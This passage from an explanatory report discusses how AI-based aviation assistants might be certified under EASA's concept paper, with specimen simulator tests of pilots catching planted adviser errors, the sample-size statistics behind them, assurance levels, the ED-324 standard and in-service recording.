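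A simulator needs to be realistic only in the respects that matter to the issue being tested. To test an explanation of a diversion, the applicant could do without simulator motion but would need believable weather reports, a controller who answers questions and a dispatcher who knows which hospitals are open. Without these, a crew who doubted the recommendation could not check it.

EASA wants the applicant to state the objectives and assumptions of each scenario before running it. If no errors occur, the scenario may have been too easy. If errors occur, the design, procedures or training may need changing, but the scenario may also have been unrealistically hard or the pilots undertrained. An applicant who chooses among these explanations after seeing the results can excuse almost any design.

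The choice of pilots matters as much as the choice of scenarios. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes including representative end users as a core best practice. It follows up a recommendation from GAMA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX reports that the industry should define the roles of different types of pilots in such trials. A test pilot can say precisely what is wrong with a display, but a first officer with 800 hours is better evidence of how an ordinary crew will use it.

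The method also partly fills a gap in EXP-12, the objective on relevant explanations, which leaves the expected outcome out of its suggested content. EASA wants the displays of automated systems to show what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. This would apply most clearly to the version of the adviser that loads a route by itself.

### The counterpart in air traffic management

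Projects in the SESAR research programme use a human performance assessment with a similar purpose. The project team lists what must be true for people to work well with the new concept: their roles suit human abilities, their tools support their tasks, they can communicate as a team, and the control centre can manage the change, including training. For each claim, the project team identifies possible problems and collects evidence through interviews, simulations and live trials as the concept matures.

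For a conflict adviser, the team might claim that a controller can check a proposed heading within 15 seconds, then test this in a simulation of a busy sector. The assessment mainly informs the decision to continue development and doesn't replace approval.

The air navigation service provider is largely responsible for showing that a new tool is safe in operation. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) says the provider should validate and approve a digital assistant under its own safety management system. The consortium, a European research project whose members include the Spanish aviation authority and the international arm of the British one, also points to British guidance on evaluating workload, trust and interface design with controllers in the loop.

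Many ground tools first run in shadow mode, in which the system processes real traffic but nobody acts on its output. This tests the predictions well, but it is a poor test of whether controllers would over-rely on the system's advice, because they aren't allowed to use it.

### How the objectives scale with risk

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* adjusts the amount of work to the system's AI level and assurance level. The AI level determines which objectives apply. Some apply from Level 1A, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines how strictly the applicant has to meet each objective. At the strictest level, the applicant must satisfy it "with independence", which in aviation normally means that somebody other than the developer checks the work. At the most lenient, the applicant decides whether to satisfy it.

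A system's AI level is largely independent of how safety-critical it is. A camera display that outlines the runway is only Level 1A, but it could be safety-critical if pilots depend on it in fog. A collaborative assistant that helps with passenger announcements would be Level 2B, but its mistakes would do little harm.

EASA aligns three assurance scales in one table. Development assurance levels (DAL) apply to aircraft, while AL and SWAL apply to ground software. The right-hand column lists the initial limits for supervised learning.

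| DAL | AL | SWAL | Will EASA initially accept a learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | – | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | Yes in aircraft, no on the ground |
| – | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The third row is odd because EASA treats DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 as equivalent when it scales the objectives, but then accepts the aircraft component and excludes the ground ones. The reasons EASA gives for its limits don't explain the difference, though there may be a good reason, such as the lack of a human-factors rule for controllers' equipment.

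EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of individual items inside the learned component. Proposed Issue 03 reportedly includes a one-step reduction, which would apparently relax EASA's approach for systems that make operations safer overall.

### The industry standard that leaves out the user

For conventional software, applicants rely on detailed industry standards that authorities recognise. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind and highlights it among nearly 150 standards under development.

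SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA, sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. The standard covers aircraft and ground systems, with or without a crew on board, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The highest assurance levels it covers are DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. A ground supplier at SWAL 2 could therefore follow the standard in full and still have EASA refuse the application under Issue 02.

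The standard does not cover human factors or information security. It would help the developers of the diversion adviser show that they selected their data properly, trained the network correctly and tested it on cases it had not seen, but it would not help them assess whether a captain can tell from the display that a recommendation is wrong. A separate group within the committee is working on human factors, and in August 2025 its planned activities still included choosing use cases and identifying concerns.

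The committee's first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that time, publication was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a human factors report as a draft with the same target date, and gives 30 June 2027 for a document on use cases. An applicant this autumn has to devise its own test for the explainability and teaming objectives and persuade EASA to accept it.

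### A specimen test of an explanation

EXP-12 requires an explanation that lets the user judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. The plan below would test this for the diversion adviser. Its figures are invented, and an applicant would have to justify them using the safety assessment.

Eighty two-pilot crews from several airlines take part after completing the normal training course. None of the pilots helped to develop the system. Forty crews see the recommendation with its explanation, while the other 40 see the recommendation and the usual airport data but no explanation. The second group is needed to tell whether the explanation helps pilots spot errors they would otherwise miss.

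Each crew flies six diversions over two days. The adviser is wrong in only one, which comes third or later so that the crew have had time to start trusting the adviser. Each crew sees only one error because catching it will make them more suspicious afterwards. In each group, ten crews face an outdated weather report, ten a hospital closure that is missing from the data, ten a wrong wind reading and ten an error in the landing distance.

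| Measure | How the testers collect it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of wrong advice | The airport chosen and the crew's stated reason | Pass or fail |
| Acceptance of right advice | The airport chosen | Pass or fail |
| Response time | Time from recommendation to decision | Pass or fail |
| Situation awareness | Questions during a pause with the displays blank | Diagnosis |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire | Diagnosis |

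The applicant and EASA agree on the pass criterion before the first crew arrives:

> At least 34 of the 40 crews with the explanation reject the wrong recommendation and identify what is wrong with it, including at least 7 of the 10 crews given each type of error. These crews accept at least 180 of the 200 correct recommendations. No more than 2 of the 40 crews spend more than three minutes on the wrong recommendation. The crews with the explanation reject significantly more wrong recommendations than the crews without it.

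The number 34 comes from a binomial calculation. If crews in general rejected only 70% of such recommendations, the chance that at least 34 of 40 would do so is

$$\sum_{k=34}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{40-k}\approx 0.024$$

With 33 crews, the chance would be 5.5%, just above the customary 5%. A result of 34, or 85% of the crews in the trial, therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is above 70%. The applicant also needs a margin, because a system with a true rate of 85% would miss this part of the criterion by chance about 39% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would miss it about 10% of the time.

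The limit on rejecting correct advice ensures that neither a crew nor a badly designed display can pass the test just because the crew distrusts all advice. The comparison with the second group separates the effect of the explanation from that of the pilots' own knowledge. If both groups catch 38 of 40 errors, the adviser may well be safe to use, but the applicant hasn't shown that the explanation helped.

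To help explain a failure, testers pause the simulator, blank the displays and ask the crew questions, such as how old the Birch weather report is. If the crew don't know, the display probably didn't convey it. If they know but accepted the airport anyway, the cause is more likely to be the wording, the training or too much trust. The pause should come after the decision, because asking about the report beforehand would tell the crew where to look.

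NASA-TLX asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. Suppose a captain gives 70, 20, 80, 60, 40 and 30. The plain average is 50. In the original version, she also compares the six scales in 15 pairs and picks the one that contributed more to her workload each time. If she picks them 4, 0, 5, 3, 2 and 1 times respectively, the weighted score is

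$$\frac{4\cdot70+0\cdot20+5\cdot80+3\cdot60+2\cdot40+1\cdot30}{15}\approx 65$$

The same answers produce a score of 50 or 65 depending on the version used, so the plan has to specify the version in advance. A low score is also ambiguous, because a crew who accept the advice without checking it will find the task easy.

### A specimen test of a handover

HF-09 covers changes in how tasks are divided during the flight. One danger with Proxima, EASA's hypothetical co-pilot, is that nobody is doing a particular task. In the test, thirty airline pilots each fly the approach to Frankfurt alone with the system after the autopilot has failed, and ask it to take over the radio.

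In one run, the controller calls while the pilot is making her request, so the system misses the request. If the display makes clear that the radio is still her task, she answers the call or repeats the request. The testers count a failure if the call goes unanswered for more than ten seconds. They then pause the simulator and ask her who is responsible for the next call.

Another run tests advice by having Proxima offer to take over the speed because the pilot's workload is high. The offer is sensible if the airspeed data are correct. Each pilot does this run twice, once with correct data and once with a faulty reading, and half of the pilots get the faulty reading first. Pilots can detect the fault by comparing two airspeed displays.

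The system passes if all 30 pilots answer every call and at least 26 of them refuse the faulty offer. A count of 26 supports the claim that the true rate is above 70%, the same claim the 34 crews support in the diversion test. The testers also record how long each pilot takes to refuse, because a refusal is useless once the aircraft has slowed dangerously, and they collect a NASA-TLX rating after each run.

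### What thirty successes prove

Thirty pilots without a single unanswered call looks like a perfect result. But if the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence follows from setting this chance to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

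For 30 trials, this gives a limit of 9.5%. A system that left nearly one call in ten unanswered would still have no failures in 30 trials once in every 20 tests. One failure among the 30 pilots would raise the limit to about 15%.

| True failure rate the applicant wants to exclude | Independent trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
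| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Asking the same 30 pilots to repeat the exercise helps less than it seems, because a pilot who overlooks the display once is likely to overlook it again. With *m* runs by each of *k* pilots and a correlation ρ between one pilot's runs, the data are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Ten runs each, with a correlation of 0.3, turn 300 runs into the equivalent of 81. However often the 30 pilots repeat the exercise, they can never provide more than 100.

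Small trials are much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If a label confuses three pilots in ten, a trial with ten pilots has a 97% chance of including at least one whom it confuses. If it confuses one pilot in 20, that chance is only 40% with ten pilots and about 79% with 30. Trials with ten pilots are therefore worth running at several stages of development, even though none of them can establish a failure rate.

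EASA similarly concludes in AMC 25.1302 that no validated method can reliably predict how probable crew errors are, and that criteria for error frequency are not feasible in such evaluations. It wants the evidence on crew errors to complement the system safety assessment but stay separate from it.

The specimen tests can set such criteria without contradicting EASA's position, because the testers plant the errors and so know how many chances the crews had to catch one. In ordinary flying, nobody can count the occasions on which a pilot might have misread a display. But the result applies only to errors like those planted. If 34 of 40 crews catch outdated weather reports and similar faults, that is little evidence of how crews would handle a fault that nobody thought of.

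An applicant may still want to use the crew's checking to argue for a lower assurance level. Suppose the crew reject 70% of wrong recommendations, the rate that the diversion test supports. Three in ten still get through, so checking reduces the number of harmful recommendations by a factor of about three. The acceptable probability of a failure usually changes by a factor of 100 from one severity class to the next, for example from one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure to one in ten million for a hazardous one. Certification doesn't multiply these numbers, because severity classes depend on the effects of a failure, but even if it did, a factor of three would fall far short of the usual difference between classes.

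Human-factors evidence instead supports an argument about the design. For the diversion adviser, the applicant can show that an outdated report is a foreseeable error, that the display gives the report's age, that crews in the trial noticed it and asked for a newer report, and that they had time to choose another airport. EASA can examine each step of the argument and ask for a change where one is weak. If an error can't be reversed, EASA recommends a guard, an interlock or an additional confirmation, which discourages the error without relying on an estimate of how often pilots make it.

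### Replacing the second pilot

The statistics become more demanding if an applicant wants to fly with fewer pilots, as Proxima would. CS 25.1523 governs the minimum crew of a large aeroplane, and an appendix to CS-25 lists workload factors to consider, such as how easily the crew can operate the necessary controls. These factors help assess whether one person can do all the work, but they don't directly cover whether that person notices her own mistakes.

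HF-27 covers that by taking the two-person crew as its standard of comparison. Suppose two-pilot crews catch 80% of planted errors and a single pilot with Proxima does equally well. To rule out a deficit of more than 10 percentage points, with the usual 5% risk of a false pass and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\cdot 2\cdot 0.8\cdot 0.2}{0.1^2}\approx 198$$

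That means 198 crews and 198 single pilots, or nearly 600 people. With 20 in each group, a difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed, and the applicant might present finding no significant difference as proof that the two arrangements are equal.

A simulator session also leaves out much of what a second pilot contributes. A lone pilot may perform well for two hours in the afternoon but much worse in the sixth hour of a night flight, when she is tired and has nobody to talk to. If the other pilot is resting in the cabin, the trial has to include waking him and measuring how long he takes to understand the situation. Counting the planted errors caught in a short approach scenario would not measure the effects of fatigue and isolation or the time the resting pilot needs.

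### Attempts to apply the requirements

EASA partially applied Issue 02 to use cases from industry and research to check whether its objectives are achievable. The most detailed case, on predicting climb and descent rates for air traffic control, takes up about 26 pages, while Proxima, which is meant for full collaboration, takes up four. Proxima is imaginary, so EASA could assess whether a design might meet the teaming objectives but not whether pilots would catch the system's mistakes. Several other cases, including systems that detect birds or debris near runways, have only brief entries.

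In his DLR-supervised master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) observed that EASA requires applicants to define how and where a system will operate but doesn't specify a format or method. He adapted a tabular format from an ISO standard and applied it to PYCASX, an open-source collision avoidance program in which neural networks would replace large lookup tables to save memory.

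The method produced separate design domains for the vertical and horizontal parts of the system, in more detail than earlier descriptions of the same use case. Werner concluded that developers can meet most of the requirements he considered. These include the task allocation between pilot and system, on which any test of teaming depends. But the exercise was done on paper and covered operating conditions and learning assurance, not explanations.

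The SafeTeam Consortium examined three digital assistants from a regulator's point of view. One forecasts how complex the traffic in a control sector will become. The consortium found that this tool gave no indication of uncertainty and had no way to detect when its predictions deteriorated, although EASA's monitoring objectives require both. It also found no dedicated certification route for such purely advisory tools, and no clear division of responsibility if a forecast contributes to an incident.

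The consortium suggested methods such as NASA-TLX to investigate over-reliance on the tool. This questionnaire would be a poor choice on its own because it measures workload, and a controller who has stopped checking the tool's output would report a low workload. Planting a few errors in the output to see whether controllers catch them would be more informative.

Another assistant warns A320 pilots that an approach is likely to become unstable, based on airline flight data and readings taken between 10 and 4 miles from the runway. On a standard approach at 140 knots, an aircraft 4 miles out is at about 1,300 feet and reaches 1,000 feet, the common limit for a stable approach, roughly 25 seconds later. A warning based on the last readings would therefore leave little time for corrections.

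Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do about it. The SafeTeam Consortium took this as a reason to doubt the assistant's value, but pilots who overlook a developing problem won't remember overlooking it. Testers could settle the question better by having pilots fly the same approaches with and without the assistant and measuring how early they correct the speed or height.

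The assistant gives its warning as text and offers no advice, so it is probably Level 1A under EASA's definitions. The specific explainability objectives would then not apply, but a pilot who reads that her approach will become unstable still needs to know whether to change her speed or her height.

EASA's published material does not make clear whether any Level 1B or Level 2 system has been approved. In March 2024, EASA said the certification framework for "the first applications" was still to be established project by project. Werner wrote in January 2025 that no certification process was available for AI-based systems in aviation, and the cockpit decision aid that Ryan reported on in September 2026 was a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference. A system may still have been approved, since special conditions can apply to a single project well before general rules exist.

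### Recording what the system did

Trials can't show how often a system will fail or how crews will treat it after several years, so much of the evidence has to come from the system's use in service. EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. This supports both routine monitoring and accident investigation.

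An investigator who wants to know why the adviser recommended Birch needs the exact inputs and network version, as well as the text on the display, so that she can run the case again and test whether the displayed reason was the real one. If the supplier has since retrained the network and kept no copy of the earlier version, she would be testing a different system. The record should also show what the crew did, including which details they opened and how long they took to decide.

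The volume of data depends on the system. The diversion adviser can keep everything, because sixty four-byte inputs stored every second come to less than 9 megabytes over a ten-hour flight. A landing camera that stores ten one-megabyte images a second would produce 36 gigabytes an hour. Its designers may have to keep only the images around warnings and disagreements, which would lose the images where the network was confidently wrong and nobody noticed.

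For routine monitoring, EASA wants the applicant to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service, so that the monitoring can show whether the design assumptions still hold. The ideal measure would be how many wrong recommendations crews accept, but in service nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong.

Crews' checks are easier to count. Suppose that in the trials, crews asked for newer weather in 80% of cases where the report was more than 30 minutes old. If that share falls to 60% across the airline over the next 200 such cases, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the normal sampling error is only about 3 percentage points. The crews may have learned that old reports are rarely a problem on their routes, or they may have come to trust the adviser too much. Reviewing a sample of the recorded cases would help distinguish the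 two.

Such records also show which pilots skip their checks, and pilots who fear punishment may open every detail without reading it. EASA requires compliance with data protection law and wants users to know when a system records personal data. An airline that wants reliable data should go further and agree with its pilots, before the first flight, on who may see the records and why.

The original evidence may no longer be valid after the network is retrained. EASA expects to need new guidance on which changes to an approved AI design count as major. A retrained network might rank options better on average but make different mistakes, which crews trained on the old version wouldn't expect. Engineers can run both versions on the recorded cases and compare their recommendations and explanations. If the recommendations differ in 3 cases out of 1,000, reviewing those cases may be enough, but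 if the deciding factor in the explanation changes in 200, the applicant should test the new version with crews again.
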